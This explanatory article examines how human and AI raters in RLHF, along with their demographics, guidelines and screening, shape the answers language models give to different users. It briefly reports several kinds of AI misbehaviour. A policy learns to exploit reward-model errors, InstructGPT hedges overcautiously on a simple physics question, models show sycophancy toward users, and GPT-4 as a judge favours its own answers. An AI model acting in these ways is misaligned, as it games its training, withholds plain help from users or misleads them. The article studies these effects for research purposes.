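# How human raters shape the answers language models give to different users

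## How ratings of answers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer a question instead of continuing it. Much of this further training uses the judgments of raters, whom companies also call labelers or annotators. A rater reads a question and two or more answers, then marks the answer they think is best. Developers train the model on these judgments through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

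Language models have far fewer raters than users. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, whose training became the template for later assistants. The users of such assistants differ from any group of 40 people in country, politics, schooling and command of English. One concern is that a trained model may express the opinions of some demographic groups more than those of others. Another is that it may write simpler or poorer answers for users who appear less expert. Whether raters cause either problem depends on how their ratings are used in training.

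### One question, from web text to trained assistant

Training starts with pretraining, long before raters are involved. The model reads an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict each next word or piece of a word. It gains a great deal of knowledge this way, but no firm habit of answering. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, the pretrained model behind InstructGPT, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more writing assignments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to compare styles of answer. A pretrained model might respond to that question with useful advice or with a list of other questions about sleep, since web pages contain both.

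Developers next train the model on example answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote answers to prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. For the sleep question, a contractor might have written that one should keep a regular bedtime, avoid caffeine late in the day and darken the bedroom. By imitating such answers, the model learns to reply in the form of an assistant. Today stronger models write most of these examples because, according to Lambert, their answers are better than those most human writers can produce in quantity.

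Ratings enter at the third step, when the model can already answer the sleep question in many ways. One answer might give the contractor's three tips in a single sentence, while another might have headings, a numbered plan for tonight, a list of daily habits and a closing note about seeing a clinician. A rater reads and ranks the answers. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Such pairs, together with their prompts, are called preference data. A preferred answer need not be good, since the rater only judged it better than the other answers shown.

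The raters were not the people who had asked the questions. Ouyang and colleagues told them to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, and to skip a prompt if its task was very unclear. The raters could not see where an answer would appear. About a fifth of the prompts in this step (6,623 of some 33,000) came from the contractors themselves, because the project needed instruction-like prompts before it had customers who sent them. The rest came from OpenAI customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so the group leaned toward those employees' networks. More than 96% of the data was in English. To save money, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, although two contractors who saw the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time.

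No company could pay people to judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to score answers in their place. It takes in a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the score. InstructGPT's reward model was one of the smaller GPT-3 models, with 6 billion parameters, and the researchers replaced its output layer so that it produced a score instead of a next word. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that raters preferred tend to score above the ones they rejected, using a standard formula that links the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers the first answer. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has read, though imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their raters, the models correctly predicted the choices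 of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which the raters agreed with one another.

The last step trains the assistant itself, called the policy at this stage. The policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model from the imitation step, because otherwise it will learn to write answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model scores the answer with headings above the one-sentence answer, the policy will use headings more often, on the sleep question and probably on many others. InstructGPT went through this step on about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels, so raters influenced this step only through the reward model.

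An instruction to raters may also have shaped how InstructGPT answers questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model was overly cautious partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. If so, raters would have preferred hedged answers, the reward model would have learned to score hedging highly, and the policy would have learned to hedge. The researchers did not test this by changing the guidance and training again.

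Developers have since added other training methods. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of the book, treats RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training. Another part rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so raters' preferences have little influence there. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Preferences still determine much of what no program can check, such as tone, length, structure, how much to explain, and what to say about a contested question. Differences in these qualities might also make an answer suit one group of users better than another.

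### A shifted default and a persona-dependent answer

A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, because the quality of an answer depends on what was asked. Prompts often also contain information about the user. They may state the user's job or age, or hint at them through dialect, spelling mistakes or technical vocabulary. The reward model can use any such user cue when it scores an answer. Suppose raters tended to prefer short, plain answers when a prompt contained errors typical of someone learning English. The reward model could learn this pattern and would then score the one-sentence answer about sleep higher for the learner and the detailed answer higher for everyone else.

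Sensitivity of this kind is often desirable. One of the sample prompts from the InstructGPT project asks for a summary suited to a second-grade student, and a reward model that ignored the student's grade level would be poor. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) distinguish desirable from undesirable sensitivity by whether the user's characteristics are relevant to the task. Cooking instructions should be the same for a black and a white user, but requests for notable female and male filmmakers should get different names.

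Training can therefore go wrong in two ways. A shifted default is a leaning toward some group's opinions or tastes that the model shows to every user. A persona-dependent answer changes with the user cues while the question stays the same. Discussions of bias in language models often confuse the two, understandably, since a shifted default also serves people unequally even though everyone gets the same text. For example, a model that gives everybody long, structured answers in formal English will please some readers more than others. The invented scores below, for a short and a detailed answer to the sleep question, show how each problem arises.

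| What the reward model has learned | Scores when the prompt has no cue (short / detailed) | Scores when the prompt suggests a beginner (short / detailed) | What the policy learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers are better | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 | Detailed answers for everyone |
| Detailed answers are better, and any answer to a beginner earns an extra point | 4 / 6 | 5 / 7 | Detailed answers for everyone |
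| Detailed answers are better, except for beginners | 4 / 6 | 6 / 4 | Short answers for apparent beginners, detailed ones for the rest |

In the middle row, the reward model treats beginners differently but the policy does not, because training compares an answer with other answers to the same prompt, so a bonus they all share cancels out. Demir and colleagues found both a shared bonus and one that differs between answers in Skywork, a publicly available reward model, using requests to which race and gender were irrelevant. Identical answers scored about 0.24 points higher on average, in the model's own units, when the prompt mentioned a white rather than a black person or a man rather than a woman. This difference cancels out in training because it applies to every answer to the prompt. An answer also scored better under the prompt that had produced it than under the same prompt with the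 race or gender changed, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This smaller effect does not cancel, because it favors some answers over others, and it rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the person in the prompt.

By itself, the make-up of the rater pool only shifts the model's default for every user. If all raters are university graduates who choose detailed answers whoever seems to be asking, the standard reward model learns only to favor detail, because it receives the prompt and the answers but no information about the rater. If the raters instead prefer brevity, the default shifts toward shorter answers, again for every user. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular set of contractors, under instructions from a particular set of researchers, on prompts from a particular set of customers.

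Reward models match the opinions of some demographic groups better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven public reward models to score the possible answers to opinion-survey questions, then compared the scores with the views of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across all seven. This is evidence of a default that favors some groups. It does not show that raters created the default, because reward models absorb many opinions in pretraining, before they are trained on any ratings.

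To get a persona-dependent answer, something must tie user cues to the answer that wins. The tie can come from the ratings, if raters choose differently when the apparent asker is different, or from what the reward model learned before the ratings. There are four possible routes:

- Raters guess what the imagined user wants, and someone who pictures a beginner may prefer the simpler of two answers even though they would have chosen the other for themselves.
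- Raters who write their own prompts leave their own cues in them, so the reward model can connect a dialect or a line of work with the tastes of the people who have it.
- Some kinds of user are rare in the data, which leaves the reward model to score answers for them by extending patterns it learned from others.
- The reward model brings associations from pretraining, for instance between unconventional spelling and little schooling, and the ratings may never correct them.

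The conditions for all four were present in the InstructGPT project, but this does not show that any of them operated there. The rater pool can still contribute to them, because raters' backgrounds may influence who they imagine wrote a prompt and what they think that person would like.

The first two routes also conflict with each other. Lambert lists as an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Separating the two jobs is meant to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, since people who rate replies to their own prompts may reward agreement with their own views. It would also break the link between a rater's cues and that rater's tastes. But the rater would then be a stranger who has to guess what the writer wanted. Separating the jobs is also awkward in practice,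 because it is hard to continue a conversation over several turns if the person having it can't choose among the replies.

### When AI models supply the ratings

In much of current practice, the rater is a language model. It reads the prompt and the candidate answers and picks one, and its choices go into the preference data in place of a person's or alongside them. This is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a term the company Anthropic introduced in its work on Constitutional AI, where a written list of principles guides the judging model. Much of its appeal is its lower cost. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI comparison at less than a cent.

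Humans still rate some of the answers used in training. Some developers send the difficult comparisons to humans and leave the rest to a model, and NVIDIA has combined human preference data from Scale AI with labels from language models. Academic studies find that AI labels train models about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of the preference data for the newest models comes from humans, so any claim about how much today's raters influence those models is uncertain, including the claim that they no longer matter.

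AI labeling makes human raters' influence less direct but doesn't necessarily remove it. The judging model has usually been post-trained itself, often partly on human ratings, so earlier raters' preferences can pass into the new data. The model has never met the user either, and it may draw on the same cues as a human rater. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI preference data is consistent but more biased. If that holds for user cues, AI labeling could strengthen a persona-dependent pattern. When forty contractors each picture the user differently, the effects on their ratings partly cancel out, but a single judging model that associates clumsy English with a need for simple answers would repeat that association in every label.

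## Who the raters are and what they are told to reward

Companies that build language models often disclose little about their raters. Meta, for example, revealed only that it had used over a million comparisons for Llama 2, as *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out. Research papers and public datasets give more detail. They describe pools of a few dozen to several thousand people, who differ in nationality, schooling and how the developers chose them.

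### Early rater pools

OpenAI found the InstructGPT raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary survey, and 19 of the 40 or so replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree, though none had a doctorate. Here 22% is only about four people, and the contractors who did not reply may have differed from those who did.

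Anthropic recruited its raters in the United States, mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company's paper on the work, reports that roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed their work. The researchers kept working with those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, because they guessed that these people would also judge answers well. Spot checks suggested that work from raters in other countries was considerably lower in quality, but the researchers did not study this systematically.

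The raters for Sparrow, a chatbot made by DeepMind, all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were white, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). OpenAssistant, an open-source project, relied on volunteers. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), 270 of them answered a survey announced on Discord, a chat platform. Most identified as male, but their education and knowledge of AI varied widely. The most active volunteers were probably also the most likely to respond.

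These groups differ too much to treat "the raters" as one population. If raters' backgrounds determined which opinions a model expresses, a model trained on ratings from young graduates from Manila and Dhaka should express different opinions from one trained on ratings from white Britons. Whether it does depends on how much people's choice of answers varies with their background.

### Specialists and AI raters

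Later datasets used many more raters and began to match them to the subject. For HelpSteer2, researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA recruited about 1,000 people in the United States through Scale AI. These raters were fluent in English but had no expertise in programming, so the researchers removed prompts that contained code or were in other languages. They added such prompts in the next version, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which used over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. For most types of prompt, raters had to meet an entry requirement.

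| Type of prompt | Share of the data | Entry requirement | Most common locations of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46% | No special requirement | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 12% | Degree in a relevant subject | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
| Programming | 22% | Work experience in software engineering | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Languages other than English | 20% | Fluency in the language | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

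Seventy-seven countries may sound like a worldwide pool, but for general questions about 85% of the raters were in just three English-speaking countries.

Matching raters to subjects they know should help them notice mistakes, but it also means that a physics graduate may judge the answer to a question from someone who has never studied physics. The graduate might find an answer full of unexplained terms perfectly clear, or might overcorrect and choose an answer simpler than the user needs, though both effects are conjecture.

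Some public datasets, including UltraFeedback and Nectar from 2023, took their ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human raters. Wang and colleagues think this improved on low-quality human labels, but they note that the data can be no more accurate than GPT-4's judgment, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of similar models. They knew of no evidence on how well a model playing the part of a specialist rates answers compared with a real specialist. They report that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having access to the strongest models. NVIDIA let the HelpSteer3 raters use a search engine but forbade them to use chatbots.

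Developers also reuse one another's ratings. Skywork-Preference, a 2024 collection for training reward models, combines HelpSteer2 with other earlier datasets, some labeled by humans and some by models. A reward model trained on such a mixture reflects several rater pools, which makes it hard to trace any of its preferences to particular people.

### Rating one's own question or a stranger's

Anthropic's raters judged replies to their own messages. After each message, a rater saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. HelpSteer2's raters, like most of InstructGPT's, judged answers to other people's prompts. Over 95% of the HelpSteer2 prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users shared their conversations.

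A rater who didn't write the prompt has to infer from the text alone what the user meant and how much they already understood. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reading of a prompt may differ from what the user intended. If the prompt is just "explain inflation", for example, the rater has to guess whether the user is a schoolchild or an economics student.

Raters judging someone else's conversation may also see a version that never took place. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA kept the users' messages from shared conversations but replaced ChatGPT's replies with other models' to avoid licensing problems. The raters did not see the original replies. If a user had complained that an explanation was too complicated, the rater would see that complaint below an explanation the user had never read. Wang and colleagues checked about a hundred of these conversations before the rating began and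 concluded that unnatural ones were rare.

Having raters judge their own conversations has weaknesses too. Anthropic paid its raters to come up with things to ask, so they may not have needed the answers. The researchers did not expect them to check many facts, and the raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Because the raters were selected for good writing and also wrote the prompts, the data probably contains few of the errors and awkward phrases typical of someone who struggles with English.

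The Anthropic data offers a rough comparison of the two kinds of rating. The researchers, as strangers, rated replies in some of the raters' conversations and agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They considered this poor agreement. Some of the disagreement may have come from careless rating, some from things that only the person in the conversation knew, and some from the researchers having a different idea of what a helpful answer is. The figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

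Participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also talked to the models themselves. They first filled in a survey about how they wanted a model to behave, which let the researchers compare what people said they valued with what they preferred in conversation. The dataset links each preference to the person who holds it. However, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

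### What the guidelines reward

Written guidelines can reduce the guesswork, but developers have differed in how much guidance they give. Anthropic largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" means, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. OpenAI gave detailed instructions and revised them during the InstructGPT project. It told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

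The evaluation guidelines define a helpful answer as one that, among other things, uses clear language and addresses the question the user meant to ask, "even if they mis-asked it". Raters should not assume that "football" means American football. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task. A rater with a master's degree who follows this instruction literally will choose the answer that suits a person with a master's degree, whoever wrote the prompt.

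NVIDIA's guidelines deal more directly with how difficult an answer should be. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters choose between the two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt. Raters had to consider first whether an answer followed the instructions, then its correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. For clarity, they were told to prefer answers that were easier to understand, explained more or were better written. If two answers were otherwise tied, they were told to choose the shorter one. The clarity rule doesn't specify who should find the answer easy to understand, so each rater has to decide.

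For HelpSteer3, raters scored the complexity of an answer's language from 1, which a child under six could follow, to 5, which requires deep expertise in the field. In most cases this score should have no direct effect on which answer they prefer. But if an answer is much more or less complex than the prompt leads them to expect, raters should mark it down on another criterion. The guidelines give an example in each direction:

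- **Too simple:** a user specifically asks for a PhD-level answer and gets one with only basic concepts that children could understand. Raters should lower its score for correctness.
- **Too technical:** an answer is very hard for an average adult to understand, although a much more accessible one was possible. Raters should lower its score for clarity.

If the answers are still tied on everything else, raters may follow their own taste in complexity.

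The user in one example explicitly asks for an advanced answer, but nobody in the other asks for a simple one. A rater who follows the examples closely will therefore assume the reader is an average adult unless the prompt suggests otherwise. This could disadvantage an expert who asks a short question without mentioning their background. Once users state their level, though, the order of the criteria helps them, because correctness counts for more than clarity.

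A rater's choice between two answers can depend heavily on the reader they imagine, as an example in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines illustrates. The prompt asks for a description of photosynthesis and how light intensity affects it. One answer is long and well organized, and mentions thylakoid membranes, the Calvin cycle and non-photochemical quenching. The other is much shorter and uses fewer technical terms. NVIDIA rates the long answer slightly better for its style, formatting and additional facts.

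Two raters might judge this pair under the HelpSteer3 rules and agree that both answers are correct. One pictures a biology student, thinks the technical terms are appropriate, and gives the long answer 5 out of 5 for helpfulness and the short one 4. The other pictures a twelve-year-old with homework, marks the long answer down for clarity, and gives it 3 for helpfulness and the short one 4. Since the preference should follow the helpfulness scores, the first rater chooses the long answer and the second chooses the short one. Both have applied the rules correctly and disagree only about who asked, which they can't tell from the prompt.

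The reward model is trained on the rater's choice, with no record of the guess about the user that led to it. The complexity rule can also lead raters to base that guess on cues such as spelling mistakes, because it requires them to judge the level of an answer by what the prompt leads them to expect.

Raters' explanations suggest that complexity decides a minority of their choices, though the counts are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues searched the justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference for words such as "basic" and "easier" and found them in 0.6%. A language model they used to classify the justifications found that 8% discussed complexity. The later HelpSteer3 paper lists the same words but reports 17.1% for the older dataset and 9.2% for the new one. The discrepancy with the earlier 0.6% is unexplained. All these figures could understate the influence of the user a rater imagines, because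 a rater who writes that an answer is "clearer" may not say, or even notice, which user they had in mind.

Raters also agreed less about complexity than about helpfulness. In the final HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues measured agreement of 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for complexity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Part of this gap may be due to the complexity scores being closer together, which tends to lower the measure. More complex answers tended to receive slightly higher helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.18. This correlation covers all users together, so raters could still have preferred complex answers to expert-sounding prompts and simple answers to others.

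The guidelines also exclude some users' prompts from the data. HelpSteer3 raters had to flag prompts that contained a real person's name, address or other identifying details, and nobody rated the answers to them. This removes some cues to gender and ethnicity but leaves others, such as spelling and vocabulary. Requests for medical, legal or financial advice were excluded too, so a reward model trained only on this data would have no examples of patients asking for advice about a diagnosis.

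The companies that manage raters may also influence them. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's raters often called one answer clearly better, while the multilingual raters, supplied by Translated, more often called it only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to make stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would have made the answers differ less.

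### Screening raters for agreement

Developers often check whether raters agree with them or with one another, and drop those who do not. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested candidates for the InstructGPT project before hiring them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own, aiming for at least 75% agreement. The researchers also graded the replies candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. They wanted a team alert to the preferences of different demographic groups but could not legally hire people by demographic traits, so they asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

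Such a test can catch careless candidates, but it may also exclude careful ones with different tastes. Suppose the test has 100 comparisons, and 30 of them depend on how technical an answer should be. A candidate who prefers plainer answers than the researchers do might agree with them on only 8 of those 30. Even with 65 of the other 70 right, the candidate would score 73% and miss the cutoff. If this happens often, the people who pass will prefer technical answers more often than the applicants as a whole did. The applicants were already a narrow group, since they had all signed up for this kind of paid work.

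NVIDIA filtered ratings by how closely raters agreed with one another. For HelpSteer2, Scale AI removed the ratings of people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings out of up to five for each answer, and discarded answers on which these three differed by more than two points on the five-point helpfulness scale. The filtering removed about half of all ratings. The researchers recognized that raters can disagree because their preferences differ, not just because they misunderstood the task, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise between reducing noise and keeping data.

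The preference labels went through a similar filter, which can hide disagreement among raters. Raters chose a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If five raters gave −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the filter would keep only 1, 2 and 2. Their average rounds to 2, so the final label would favor the second answer, although two of the five raters clearly preferred the first. If those two had pictured a different kind of user, the label would not reflect their view of what that user needed.

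It is less clear how much screening changes the ratings in practice. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same companies without giving them the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened raters did. Its members also agreed with each other slightly more, 77% of the time compared with 73%, so the test does not seem to have produced an unusually uniform team. But InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 at following instructions that people with different tastes could agree on which they preferred, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether screened and unscreened raters would also agree on how technical an answer should be.

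## How far a rater's background changes which answer is preferred

The make-up of a rater pool matters only to the extent that different groups prefer different answers. Suppose 60% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates prefer the detailed answer to some question. If a developer replaced a pool of graduates with a pool of non-graduates, the detailed answer would win about 10 fewer comparisons in every 100. Replacing only half the pool would reduce its wins by about 5. Several research teams have collected ratings along with the raters' age, gender, ethnicity or country, so such gaps can be estimated. But most of them asked about values or safety rather than detail or plainness.

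### Model rankings in PRISM

The 1,500 participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* were born in 75 countries. The researchers recruited them in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two samples roughly matched the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States in age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 country studies and set quotas so that Prolific's many European workers would not dominate.

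The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models replied to the opening message. The participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and then continued with the model that scored highest. Nobody told participants what a good reply looked like. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored replies, which Elle later used to test reward models.

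The researchers ranked the 21 models based on their opening replies, then ranked them again for parts of the sample. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among American participants. A small version of Meta's Llama fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. The subject of the conversation also mattered. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but much less well when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

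Models with similar scores can easily change places, so a shift of seven places out of 21 may reflect only a small difference in scores. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the whole sample, the top ten models came out nearly level, so some of the movement between regions is probably noise. People in different regions also asked about different things. Americans brought up abortion more often than participants from any other region. The researchers balanced the three types of conversation before ranking the models, but a model that handles abortion badly could still rank lower in the United States even if Americans judged its replies exactly as everyone else did.

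Comparing people who asked the same question would be more informative. The researchers found some groups of nearly identical prompts, including "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked. People still differed in which replies they preferred, but fourteen people are too few to tell how much of the difference was due to religion.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew panels from the American sample, took the model each panel scored highest on average, and checked how well it suited others. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people did well for the population as a whole, apparently even better than representative panels, but worse for participants who weren't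 white. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. The smallest had 10, 20 or 50 members, and InstructGPT's team of about 40 raters is within that range.

In the American sample, even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others, compared with 25% if people chose at random.

### The same answers in five countries

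*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) avoided PRISM's problem of differing topics by giving everyone prompts and answers from the same set. The polling company YouGov surveyed representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for the researchers, most of whom worked at Meta. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips, and chose among four short answers to each. One answer was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3 model, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values.

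Most of these answers differed along one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. For example, a traditional answer to a user struggling with a loss might offer support through faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

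People within each country appeared to differ widely in the values they preferred, but the five countries looked much alike. This is surprising because the two scales were designed around questions on which countries differ, such as how important God is in a person's life. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday requests bring out these differences less. If so, a developer could recruit raters from many more countries and still see little change in which values raters prefer on ordinary prompts.

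The variation within countries is probably smaller than it looks. The main analysis excluded every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. A typical American saw about 14 prompts about the two scales, which would leave only five or six choices to place that person on both. With so few choices, even people who clicked at random would end up far apart.

Countries differed in how often people chose the default answer. The share was 61% in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice would give 25%. The 26-point gap between the United States and India might reflect differences in taste, in the translations or in how carefully people read. The main comparison of values excludes these choices, so it would miss this kind of difference.

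Zhang and colleagues then built a preference dataset called Community Alignment with paid raters in the same five countries. It is much larger than PRISM and less dependent on English.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |

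The last row is especially useful for studying raters. When ten people judge the same answers to the same prompt, any disagreement must come from the raters or how they did the task, not from the topic.

Raters can only express a preference if the answers differ in a way they care about. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models, when answering in English, leaned almost entirely toward secular and self-expression values. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers sampled from a model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed survival values.

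In an experiment with PRISM's prompts, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of GPT-4o, which picked whichever answer better matched a given value, such as tradition, as if every rater held the same firm view. Llama models fine-tuned on these choices among PRISM's original answers expressed the value more strongly than models without this fine-tuning only about half the time, as expected by chance. The figure rose to around 70% to 90% when the researchers instead had a model write four deliberately diverse answers to each prompt. A pool of raters with unusual values may therefore have little effect on a model if all the answers they see express the usual values.

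### Judgments of safety and offense

Differences between groups can be larger when people judge whether something is harmful. For the DICES project, Google researchers used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). In one part of the data, 104 American raters from several ethnic and age groups each judged all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and the researchers counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes".

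Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed these ratings together with others from the United States and India. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when they returned. Among Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Women and men differed much less, with 61% of women and 55% of men calling it unsafe.

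This example has an obvious connection to violence against Black Americans, but across all 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender by itself had a clear effect. Some combinations of the two did have one. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem. With only 252 raters, estimates for such specific groups depend on a few dozen people at most. The researchers had also removed 31 raters as unreliable after checking each case by hand. Frequent disagreement with other raters was one of the warning signs, so they may have removed a few people who sincerely held minority views.

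Age had a stronger effect. According to the paper's text, each older generation gave about 35% fewer "safe" ratings than the next younger one, although one figure caption describes the opposite trend.

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) measured smaller differences in the POPQUORN dataset. In one part, 262 people scored how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. The sample matched the American population in age, sex and race. On the same comments, Black raters scored about 0.29 points higher than White raters, and people aged 60 to 64 scored about 0.49 points higher than those aged 25 to 29. Men and women differed by only 0.02 points, and education made no clear difference.

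A gap of 0.29 points is about 7% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Individual raters disagreed a good deal more than this suggests. Their agreement was also 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pei and Jurgens adjusted for differences between comments but not between raters. Since each rater scored about 50 comments, one person who found everything offensive would count about 50 times as evidence about their group. This probably makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are, especially for small groups.

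### Group averages and individual raters

Guessing a person's view from their group's average is known as the ecological fallacy, and such guesses can often be wrong even when two groups differ a lot. For example, 16 of the 23 Black raters called the lynching conversation unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters. Guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be correct for 25 of the 48 people. Guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and no White rater would be correct for 32, so knowing a rater's race helps in this case, but a third of the guesses would still be wrong.

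When the gap between groups is smaller, knowing a rater's group may not help at all in predicting their choice, but the gap can still affect the data that a whole pool produces. In the invented example of graduates and non-graduates, the best guess for a graduate is the detailed answer, which will be right 60% of the time. For a non-graduate, either guess will be right half the time. Someone who guessed "detailed" for everyone would therefore do just as well without knowing any rater's education. Yet replacing one group with the other would still change the result of 10 comparisons in every 100.

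The main evidence that demographics explain little comes from Homan and colleagues. They first built a statistical model that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation, so it could allow for some people being stricter and some conversations being worse. This model accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised the figure to 60.4%.

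The comparison is slightly inexact because 44 raters had not reported their race and the larger model probably left them out. More importantly, a model that estimates how strict each rater is already includes whatever their background contributed to that strictness. If older people are stricter, for example, the individual estimates for older raters will reflect this. Adding age then gives the model little new information, even if age is part of the reason those raters are strict.

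Without the individual estimates, background and the round of data collection together accounted for about 28% of the variation. The first two rounds covered the same 990 conversations and the third covered 350 new ones, with mostly different raters each time. The ratings differed most between rounds, so background alone presumably accounted for well below 28%, though the paper's figures don't show how far below.

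Large differences between individuals also matter when the pool of raters is small. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data. With so few raters, the average preference could depend as much on who was hired as on their mix of ages or ethnicities. A group that matched the census on those traits could still have unusual preferences.

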